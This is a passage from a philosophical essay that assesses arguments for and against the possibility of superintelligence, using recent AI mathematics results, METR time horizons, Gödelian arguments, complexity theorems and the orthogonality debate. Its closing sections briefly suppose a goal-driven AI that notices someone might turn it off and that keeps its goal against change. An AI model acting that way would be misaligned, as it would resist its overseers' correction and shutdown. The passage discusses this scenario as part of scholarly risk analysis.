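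Thorstad finds Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis thin. Chalmers observes that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, where an average person would have produced nothing important. This single case comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same returns will continue for many generations. The example also equates intelligence with the ability to design machines, but some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

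These objections make a sudden explosion less likely, but Thorstad says they don't show that one is physically impossible. They do even less to show that superintelligence is physically impossible, because intelligence could reach the same level through slow growth. At 2 per cent a year, it would grow a thousandfold in almost 350 years.

The objections can also limit how far growth goes. If returns halved with every generation, as in the series above, self-improvement alone would never produce superintelligence. Only a physical limit slightly above the human level would rule out every other route as well, and Thorstad's examples don't show that such a limit exists. They show that transistors can't shrink much further, but a machine can also have more transistors or use them better.

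### The record in December 2026

AI has improved at mathematics fast enough to make expert assessments outdated within months. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't yet write a whole research paper in his field, though it could help a researcher who was stuck (quoted in Willison 2025). By the following spring OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which dates from 1946 and asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Aaronson calls it one of the central open problems of discrete geometry in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.

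AI then solved harder problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard for many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory, and published a way to compute the Fourier transform in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps.

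*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026 by the LessWrong author djbinder, is a wider count. It found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. djbinder also checked whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

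The evaluator METR measures a model's *time horizon* on software tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. They had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

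Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had done so. Time horizons are now a good candidate. But a few years of data can't refute his main claim, which is that such growth won't last. A time horizon also doesn't measure how far a model surpasses people, since skilled humans can finish a 27-hour task too, and usually do so more than half the time.

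Much of this evidence comes from tasks where a person or a computer can check the answer. Mathematicians are extending this kind of checking. Planet Musings' *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) describes an October summit at Harvard where thirty-two mathematicians discussed how to adapt to AI. One of the five working groups dealt with formalisation, which means rewriting proofs in a language that a computer can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR does find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap doesn't mean that progress on them has stopped.

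Whatever is actual is possible, so existing machines settle some questions. Machines can far surpass humans at chess and Go. They can also solve mathematical problems that defeated the best human specialists for decades, and do so at a rate the profession never approached. In programming, the METR results show that machines can match or beat skilled people on well-specified tasks, which is a smaller achievement than greatly exceeding the best of them. All this is technically feasible, the strongest kind of possibility in the chain, because people have built machines that do it. These examples don't settle whether a machine could greatly exceed the best humans at diplomacy, running a company or choosing which scientific questions are worth years of work.

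### From many domains to virtually all

The domains in which machines have surpassed humans are good evidence that they could do so in the rest if the rest are similar in whatever made success possible. This induction has the same form as Roca-Royes's reasoning about purple cows and needs the same kind of support. Suppose that machines had surpassed humans in 80 domains out of 100. If success depended on having answers that a computer can check, and the other 20 domains lacked them, inferring success in those 20 would be as weak as reasoning from Clover's foal to Joey's.

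There is some reason to think that checkable answers make success easier but aren't essential. Humans become good diplomats and managers without automatic scoring, by learning from experience and from other people. A machine could learn from the same sources and from far more cases. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 200 days a year, for 40 years holds 160,000 consultations. A system that held a million a day would pass that total in under four hours, but it would have to wait as long as any doctor to find out which patients recovered.

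The induction also assumes that most of the remaining domains have room above the human level, but nobody has measured how much. Some may have limits that are less obvious than the one in noughts and crosses. A negotiator, for example, can't get more than the other side would ever concede. Bostrom's definition allows for a few domains where machines can't do much better than humans, but if most open-ended domains were like this, superintelligence in his sense would be impossible, no matter how good machines became at mathematics.

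A third assumption is that one system can have all the abilities. The lookup table shows that they don't conflict logically, and the human population shows that a large enough collective can match the best specialist in every domain at once. Someone who thinks that Bostrom's phrase "an intellect" excludes collectives would need evidence that a single machine can have them all. General-purpose models provide some, since the same model can write programs, prove theorems and discuss medicine.

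The argument from faster brains avoids part of this difficulty because it starts from minds that already handle open-ended domains, rather than extending a list of successes one domain at a time. If its premises are true, physics allows a population of human-level minds, including the best specialists, that think a thousand times as fast as we do. Such a population would greatly outperform us wherever more thinking produces better results. That probably covers most of science, law and strategy, but not everything, since a fast-thinking diplomat, for example, would still have to wait for the other side to reply.

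## Arguments that superintelligence is impossible

Several writers deny that any machine could reach the human level, so they reject the first step of the argument from faster brains. If they are right, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is also impossible, because a machine that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains must at least match them in those domains. Some of these writers claim a stronger kind of impossibility than their premises would support.

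### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

Mathematicians can write down axioms and rules of proof so precisely that a computer could check every step. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any such formal system leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved if it covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. He showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that is true exactly if the system does not prove G. If the system proved G, G would be false, and the system could also prove G's negation. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G, so G is true.

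The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this result separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In outline:

1. Suppose that some computer matches human mathematicians at establishing truths of arithmetic.
2. Some formal system proves exactly what the computer can establish.
3. If that system is consistent, it doesn't prove its own Gödel statement, G.
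4. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. Therefore the computer doesn't match human mathematicians after all, and neither does any other computer.

Turing considered an objection of this kind in 1950. He answered that every particular machine has its limits, but that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them.

The weak point is the claim that a mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if the system is consistent*, which the computer can also prove. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for the standard axioms of arithmetic, which people understand well. But the system in Lucas's argument has to capture everything that a human mathematician could establish. It might run to billions of lines, and a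 reader might not recognise it as a description of human reasoning, let alone see that it was consistent. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960.

Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if human mathematicians are equivalent to such a system, they can't prove their own consistency either. Someone who insists that humans simply see that they are consistent assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Frege's principles about sets turned out to be contradictory, which is a reason to distrust such insight.

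Lucas replied that an inconsistent system proves everything, including that 1 equals 2, whereas people reject most falsehoods and withdraw their mistakes when somebody points them out. But engineers can also build a computer that withdraws its mistakes. Its claims at any moment need not be the theorems of a consistent formal system, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit it in the way the argument requires. Turing similarly said in a 1947 lecture that theorems like Gödel's leave open how intelligent a machine could be if it isn't meant to be infallible.

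Humans have blind spots too. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but nobody concludes from this that they are all more intelligent than Lucas.

Lucas and Penrose claim that it is logically impossible for a computer to match us. Even if their premises were true, superintelligence could still be possible. A machine that outdid every mathematician at everything except certifying its own Gödel statement would have one weakness in one domain, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for that because it requires superiority in "virtually all domains". Penrose thinks the brain uses a physical process that no computer can reproduce, but a device other than an ordinary computer might use that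 process too, as Chalmers replied to similar critics.

Most physicists doubt that any physical process can calculate something an ordinary computer can't. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) gives the usual reasons. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs everything in the universe. Quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. So an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can calculate whatever a physical process can. This claim, called the physical Church–Turing thesis, is a well-supported hypothesis about nature that nobody can prove by mathematics alone.

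### The brain as a complex system

A more recent argument accepts that the brain obeys the known laws of physics, but denies that anyone could model it well enough to reproduce its intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, is its fullest statement. Jobst Landgrebe is a scientist and AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, finds elements of several older arguments in theirs, and discusses Lucas and Penrose's beside it. Slightly condensed, it runs:

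1. An artificial general intelligence would need intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
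6. Therefore artificial general intelligence is impossible.

They mean that it will never happen, and they conclude the same about machines with the general cognitive performance of a crow. They also infer that there can be no runaway growth in machine intelligence. They argue that machines that designed better machines would need to persuade people to help them, at least at first, and that only a general intelligence could do that.

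Landgrebe and Smith separate three kinds of impossibility. Something is *technically* impossible if today's technology can't do it, and *physically* impossible if it would break a law of nature. It is *mathematically* impossible if nobody can find a solution, for reasons unrelated to shortcomings in data, hardware or human brains. Their example of technical impossibility was controlled nuclear fusion with a positive energy output. In December 2022, a few months after the book appeared, a US laboratory got 3.15 megajoules from a fusion target after delivering 2.05 to it with lasers, although the lasers drew about 300 from the grid. Advances in technology can overcome technical impossibility, but not the mathematical impossibility that Landgrebe and Smith claim for general AI.

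Their case therefore rests on what they mean by a complex system. Such a system is, among other things, *non-ergodic*, which means roughly that averages don't show how a single case will develop. Suppose that many people repeatedly stake everything they own on a coin toss that multiplies their wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. Their average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a person who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, so almost everybody is eventually ruined. Standard statistical methods can go badly wrong in such cases. Yet a few lines of code can simulate this game, so a system can be non-ergodic and still be possible to model. The brain has other features that make it hard to model, and nobody can write down rules for it as simple as those of the coin game.

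Another mark is chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a billion in a model of someone's brain doubled every tenth of a second, it would take three seconds to grow as large as the quantity being modelled. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that even an approximate model is bound to fail.

This argument would be decisive if the goal were to predict what one particular person will do next, but an AI only has to behave intelligently, and many different courses of behaviour would count. A copy of a person that starts to differ from the original after three seconds may still be just as good at chess, law and conversation. Similarly, weather models can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but they can produce a year of realistic Parisian weather.

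### Rapaport's reply and the second edition

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, develops this objection and several others. He notes that human intelligence covers a range and that a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. Humans also act on incomplete models of the world, and might be overwhelmed if they didn't. Landgrebe and Smith object that an inadequate model of language might lead a machine to give a routine answer to an urgent cry for help. Rapaport replies that people under pressure sometimes do this too. Similarly, a self-driving car can have fewer serious accidents than human drivers without a mathematical proof that it is safe.

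Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith run together two meanings of "cannot". It could mean that nobody now knows how to model complex systems, or that no method could ever exist. They need the stronger claim, but most of their evidence concerns existing mathematics. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will halt, by showing that assuming such an algorithm exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. Instead they argue that the advance needed is more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled it out. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

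He also rejects the premise that emulating the brain is the only way to build a general AI. Engineers built aircraft that fly without feathers, and they didn't need to understand feathers completely to do it. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that people can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. Landgrebe and Smith say they consider and reject the alternatives, but ruling out every alternative is a much larger task than showing that one approach is hopeless.

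In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep their core argument and, according to their page for the book, now apply it to large language models and add a chapter on the limits of physics. In a direct reply to Rapaport, they deny that their argument requires a perfect emulation, and say that people can't model even a foraging parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness. They argue that human mathematics can describe regularities but not irregularities, almost certainly because of the biology behind our mathematical abilities.

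This answer addresses the charge of perfectionism but weakens the claim of mathematical impossibility. If the obstacle lies in human biology, it limits human mathematicians but might not limit agents with different mathematical abilities. It also isn't clear that builders need the kind of model described. Evolution produced the parrot without one. Engineers train a large neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve, and they often can't predict what it will do without running it.

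According to Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 essay *Why machines will still not rule the world*, the view that a computer could do whatever a brain does draws partly on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly point out that these theorems don't show how to find the right network, just as Block's argument doesn't show how to fill in his lookup table. But they accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, some program does what a brain does. Their premises could then show at most that nobody will find that program, which would bear on whether superintelligence is technically feasible but wouldn't show that it is physically impossible.

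### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

Some critics accept that thinking could be a form of computation, but argue that engineers could never obtain the right program by training on data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present a theorem to this effect. It concerns the following problem:

- *Given:* a way to draw examples from a probability distribution D, and a limit on the length of the program. Each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it.
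- *Find:* a program within the limit that, in situations drawn from D, behaves appropriately more often than a random choice would.

If there are N possible behaviours and *m* of them are appropriate in a given situation, a random choice succeeds with probability *m*/N. The program has to beat this by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become longer and more complicated. The theorem is striking because this standard looks very low, and if even a slight improvement on chance is out of reach, so is human-level performance.

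The theorem is that the problem is *intractable*, meaning that no method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the case's size. In the hardest cases, the work eventually outgrows any such power, as the number of entries in Block's table does.

The proof shows that a quick solution would also solve a problem that other researchers had already shown to be hard. The problem is to tell from examples whether some short program predicts them perfectly or no program of roughly that length does noticeably better than chance. An engineer with a quick learning method could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program succeeded, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second would. But this problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a quick method for it would yield quick methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling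 and logistics, for which nobody has found one. Computer scientists generally assume that no such methods exist, and the theorem depends on this assumption.

It also depends on what D may be. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects that the paper he criticises discusses a distribution of human behaviour in its abstract and informal introduction, but its proof in the appendix lets D be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. Some of those distributions are very hard to learn. For example, each situation could be a long number, and the correct response a single bit that a secure cipher computes from that number with a secret key. A short program that contains the key gets every answer right, but somebody who sees only examples will probably never do better than guessing at random,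 because ciphers are designed to prevent that.

A proof that some distributions are hard to learn doesn't apply to human behaviour until somebody shows that human behaviour is one of them. It could be, but the proof gives no reason to think so. People's actions contain many patterns that are easy to notice, since parents, teachers and advertisers rely on them.

Guerzhoy also sees two general barriers to repairing the proof. One is that a repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like". The other is that every real learning system has built-in tendencies to favor some patterns over others, and its success depends on how well these fit the data. Children must have suitable tendencies, because nearly all of them come to behave like humans within about twenty years. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a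 child's brain. That would show only that the tendencies took a long time to evolve. Engineers might find suitable ones more quickly.

Intractability is also a claim about a problem's hardest cases. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. But in 2006 a team found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points from the design of a computer chip. Rapaport similarly replies to Landgrebe and Smith that some complex systems might be possible to model even if there is no efficient way to model them all.

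Van Rooij and colleagues claim that building human-level AI by learning is impossible in practice, which is weaker than the logical impossibility that Lucas and Penrose claim. Their premises support only the even weaker conclusion that no single learning method works quickly for every distribution. Even a corrected version of their theorem would cover only systems that learn from examples of human behaviour, so it would not apply to a system that learned Go by playing against itself, or one that learned to write proofs by having a computer check them.

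### Whether anyone could recognise a superintelligence

People sometimes cite another result as though it counted against superintelligence. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program displays superintelligence, so people might not know when superintelligent machines had arrived. They base this on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

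Applied to superintelligence, the reasoning is:

1. Suppose that an algorithm could tell, for any program, whether it is superintelligent.
2. Let S be a superintelligent program.
3. Take any other program T, and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T ever halts, behaves exactly like S.
4. The new program is superintelligent if T halts. If T runs forever, the new program never answers anything, so it isn't superintelligent.
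5. The algorithm could therefore tell whether T halts, whatever T is.
6. But Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so there is no such algorithm.

The second step assumes that the program S exists. If no program could be superintelligent, recognising superintelligent programs would be easy, because an algorithm that always answered "no" would never be wrong. The result therefore can't be evidence that superintelligence is impossible. It doesn't show that superintelligence is possible either, since it assumes that S exists. And S only has to be a program in the mathematical sense, like Block's lookup table, which nobody could ever store or run.

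The result rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. People can still tell that some programs halt and that a pocket calculator isn't superintelligent.

Fox doubts that Rice's theorem applies to superintelligence. The theorem concerns only what a program computes, not how long it takes. If someone added pointless loops to a brilliant program so that it gave the same answers a billion years later, the two versions would be equivalent for the theorem's purposes, but few people would call the slow one superintelligent. Fox also imagines a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question, and points out that a superintelligence would have to beat humans at tasks that require speed, such as chess with a minute on each player's clock. If superintelligence involves a time limit, as Fox conjectures, Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether an algorithm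 could recognise it. Fox thinks superintelligence "may well be decidable", though nobody has shown that it is.

Whether people can determine that a machine is superintelligent depends on the definition. If a superintelligence is any machine that beats Genewein and colleagues' panel of experts on a fixed list of problems before a deadline, people can run the machine until the deadline and mark its answers. If the definition covers questions of unlimited length, no finite examination could include them all, and the problem may be undecidable even with a time limit. In either case, the result concerns what people could find out about a machine, so it bears on epistemic possibility and not on whether superintelligence is physically possible.

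Fox separately argues that superintelligent programs exist if generally intelligent ones do. Someone who denies this has to hold that machines can't become much more intelligent than humans, perhaps because every advance in one domain comes with a weakness in another. Fox thinks this becomes harder to defend each time machines overtake people in another domain. This isn't a proof, but it means that Fox, who has done the most to correct the undecidability argument, also accepts its assumption that some programs are superintelligent.

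### Existing machines and the burden of proof

An argument that would also rule out an existing machine must contain a mistake. Lucas and Penrose's argument passes this test. AI systems that prove famous conjectures in a form a computer can check work inside a formal system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule that out. The undecidability argument also passes, since it doesn't rule out any machine.

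Two of Landgrebe and Smith's claims are harder to defend, given what AI can already do. Rapaport quotes one of them, that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, with occasional lapses. Landgrebe and Smith also call these models narrow AI because, they say, the models can respond only to prompts about the contents of their training data. This is hard to reconcile with AI proofs of conjectures that specialists had failed for decades to prove. Their conclusion that general AI is impossible conflicts with the existence of these systems only if Chen and his co-authors were right to argue in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence.

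Language models also count against van Rooij and colleagues' argument. If a million of Block's 10^15 twenty-word sentences were appropriate replies to a given remark, a sentence chosen at random from the 10^15 would be appropriate once in a billion attempts. A model that replied appropriately only half the time would be 500 million times better than chance. No single system can contradict the theorem, because it concerns how the work grows as situations get longer. But the models' success is strong evidence that ordinary conversation isn't one of the distributions that are too hard to learn.

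None of these failures shows that superintelligence is possible. Guerzhoy says that he has not proved the opposite of what van Rooij and colleagues claim. A proof of impossibility needs a premise that covers every design, as the conservation of energy covers every perpetual motion machine. Landgrebe and Smith's premise that emulating the brain is the only route would cover every design if it were true. The argument from faster brains, which is for possibility, needs a similarly strong premise, that nothing in physics prevents fast components from doing what neurons do. The evidence for this premise is better than the evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's, since computers already do much of what people once thought only brains could do, but it isn't proof.

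An argument against superintelligence could succeed without ruling out human-level AI, by showing that most open-ended domains have little room above the best human performance. Lucas, Penrose, Landgrebe, Smith and van Rooij do not argue this way.

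## What may be inferred from the possibility of superintelligence

Many possible things don't exist. A golden mountain is possible, for example, but nobody has ever found one. So superintelligence may never exist, even if it is possible. Only one well-known kind of argument claims to infer a thing's existence from its mere possibility, and it is an argument for the existence of God.

### From possibly existing to existing

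Leibniz demanded a proof that God is possible because he thought God's existence would follow from it. The modal ontological argument spells out how. In 1974 the philosopher Alvin Plantinga defined a maximally great being as one that exists necessarily and is by its nature all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect. If "God" means such a being, the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is:

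1. It is possible that God exists.
2. Necessarily, if God exists, then it is necessary that God exists.
3. Therefore it is possible that it is necessary that God exists.
4. Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.
5. Therefore it is necessary that God exists, and so God does exist.

The fourth step, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary (◇□*p* → □*p*), is a theorem of S5, the usual logic of metaphysical possibility. In S5 every possible world is possible relative to every other, so whatever is necessary in one world is true in all of them, and therefore necessary in ours.

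The argument is valid, but it defines God as existing necessarily. This makes the second step true by definition, so the conclusion depends on whether such a being is possible. An atheist can start instead from the premise that God might not have existed. By the same definition, God exists in every possible world or in none, so if there is a possible world without God, God is impossible. The two starting premises can't both be true, and neither seems more plausible without some further reason. Plantinga himself said that the argument perhaps doesn't prove its conclusion, only that it is rational to accept it.

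A similar argument for a superintelligent machine would fail at the second step. If such a machine exists, it doesn't exist necessarily, because its builders might not have built it. Defining a "necessary superintelligence" as one that exists in every possible world would make the first step fail instead. The universe could have contained nothing but hydrogen, so no machine exists in every possible world. Evidence from brains and existing computers doesn't help the argument, since they too might not have existed.

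S5 does imply that if superintelligence is metaphysically possible, then it could not have been impossible. This is compatible with nobody ever building one.

Some people rely on time instead of logic. Given long enough, they say, whatever can happen will happen. This is nearly right if the chance stays above some fixed level. If there were a 1 per cent chance of somebody building a superintelligence in each century, the chance of nobody doing so in a thousand centuries would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But possibility doesn't guarantee a steady chance. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent this century and halves every century afterwards, perhaps because resources run out. The chance that nobody ever builds one is then

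0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

which never falls below 0.81, however many centuries pass.

### How much a proof of possibility adds

A proof that superintelligence is possible might still make its construction more likely in our estimation. How much more likely depends on what we believed before. Nobody can build something impossible, so

credence that somebody will build one = credence that it is possible × credence that somebody will build one if it is possible

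Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.95 that superintelligence is possible, and a credence of 0.4 that somebody will build one if it is. Her credence that somebody will build one is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. If she then reads a conclusive proof that superintelligence is possible, her credence that somebody will build one rises to 0.40. Ben agrees with her about the 0.4, but his credence that superintelligence is possible is only 0.3. The same proof raises his credence that somebody will build one from 0.12 to 0.40.

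The proof that superintelligence is possible matters a great deal to Ben but hardly at all to Anna. A proof that it is impossible would affect Anna much more, because it would lower her probability from 0.38 to zero. This is one reason sceptics have more to gain from arguments about possibility than people who already expect superintelligence do.

It also matters which kind of possibility somebody proves. Suppose Clara has a credence of 0.99 that superintelligence is metaphysically possible, 0.9 that it is physically possible if it is metaphysically possible, 0.8 that it is feasible if it is physically possible, and 0.5 that somebody will build one if it is feasible. Her credence that somebody will build one is the product of all four.

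| What somebody proves to Clara | Her credence that somebody will build one |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.356 |
| Metaphysical possibility | 0.36 |
| Physical possibility | 0.40 |
| Technical feasibility | 0.50 |

An argument from conceivability, even a perfect one, would therefore change her credence by less than half a percentage point.

These calculations assume that we learn nothing else from the proof. That is reasonable for a proof like the one based on Block's lookup table, which provides no information about how to build anything practical. But if the proof were a workable design, Anna should also raise her 0.4, since the design would make superintelligence much easier to build.

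### Credence zero

Many philosophers who work on probability accept *regularity*, the rule that only what is impossible should get credence zero. The main reason is that evidence can't raise a credence of zero. By Bayes's theorem, people update a credence by multiplying it by a factor that depends on how well the claim predicted the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. So someone who gave superintelligence a credence of zero would have to keep it at zero even if a machine outperformed every expert on Earth.

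Others think that some possible things do have probability zero. In 2007, Timothy Williamson asked how probable it is that a fair coin tossed forever will land heads every time. If that probability is *x*, then *x* is the probability of heads on the first toss, which is 1/2, multiplied by the probability of heads on all the later tosses. The later tosses are also an endless series, so the probability that they all land heads is *x* too. Therefore *x* = *x*/2, and *x* must be zero, although an endless run of heads is possible. Defenders of regularity had hoped to use infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Williamson's equation rules those out as well. Some defenders reply that the equation is wrong because the series is slightly more likely to be all heads without the first toss.

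Regularity also makes more sense as a rule about epistemic possibility than as a rule about metaphysical possibility. Consider the ten claims that the digit of pi in decimal place 10^100 is 0, that it is 1, and so on up to 9. Nine of them are metaphysically impossible, so a rule about metaphysical possibility would permit a credence of zero in those nine. That would be a mistake, because we don't know which nine they are and should give each of the ten a credence of about 0.1.

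Even if regularity is correct, it sets no minimum credence above zero. A person who gives superintelligence a credence of 10^(−50) obeys the rule. A possibility can therefore mean very little in practice. Nobody plans for their head to rearrange itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, although classical thermodynamics allows it, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) points out in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*.

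### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Arguments about what people should do usually add a premise about what a superintelligence would want. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI could end humanity:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
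3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Bostrom calls the second premise the *orthogonality thesis*. The usual example is a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. The first concerns *general* intelligence, the broad human kind, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence extends. The second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

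Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. Somebody brought up to spend their life counting grains of sand could come to see that this was pointless, and a superintelligence should be at least as good at reconsidering its goals. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the source of the danger is unclear. AlphaGo is already superhuman at pursuing its goal, but it has no information about anything beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to recognise that other things affect its chances of winning, such as whether somebody is about to turn it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, with a general, who also decides which battles are worth fighting. They ask why a machine that can think about its situation as broadly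 as the general does would never think about whether winning at Go matters.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent machine might well consider changing its goal, but would probably keep it, because it would judge any new goal by its present one. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would choose whichever led to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine that offers it 10^17 paperclips to change its goal, but even then it would be changing its goal to get more paperclips. He concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

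Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that a Go-playing superintelligence ought to be able to have, such as that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from coming to accept it. The machine could consider this claim, but if "negative utility" means winning fewer games, the claim is false, other things being equal. More intelligent agents are better at rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

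I think this answers the charge that the argument depends on two meanings of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon need a machine's reflection on its goals to lead it towards goals that are safe for us. Häggström suggests this could happen if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. He admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of any kind, which the Tall Order denies.

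Even the Tall Order might not protect us. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a machine that acted on it might replace humans with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström argues that we should give the Tall Order a probability strictly between zero and one. Suppose that probability is 0.3, and that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the objection lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Müller and Cannon come fairly close to agreeing. They accept that a powerful instrumental AI could do great damage, and they say the existential risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake and they may be wrong.

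### From "can" to "probably will"

The orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence *can* go with any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an EA Forum post, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then relying on stronger ones. One is that AI has a substantial chance of being hostile. Another is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so AI is almost certain to be hostile. When the post polled readers on what the thesis implies, 14 out of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 out of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that even people who know the thesis disagree about what it means.

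Goertzel makes a similar criticism of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the dangers of AI. He accepts that most possible minds wouldn't care about humans. But he argues that engineers influence a machine's goals by designing it, teaching it and working with it, so they aren't picking a mind at random from all the possible ones.

Of the roughly 12 million (26^5) possible strings of five letters, only about one in 900 is a word allowed in Scrabble. Yet nearly every five-letter string in a novel is a word, because novelists choose their words. Goertzel's point similarly shows that we can't infer how likely a dangerous mind is by counting possible minds. It doesn't show that AI will be safe, since engineers can fail to get what they want in ways that novelists seldom do. For the same reason, we can't infer how likely people are to build a better mind than ours from Chalmers's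 claim that human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds.

Critics of the orthogonality thesis sometimes make the opposite mistake. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values. In living things the two evolved together, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be true of every animal that has ever lived, but facts about how animals evolved cannot refute a claim about what is possible in principle. They do bear on how likely strange goals are, especially in machines that learn from human behaviour.

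### Danaher's two conclusions

A related question is how unlikely a scenario has to be before people may ignore it. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2015) thinks the debate about AI risk has never settled this.

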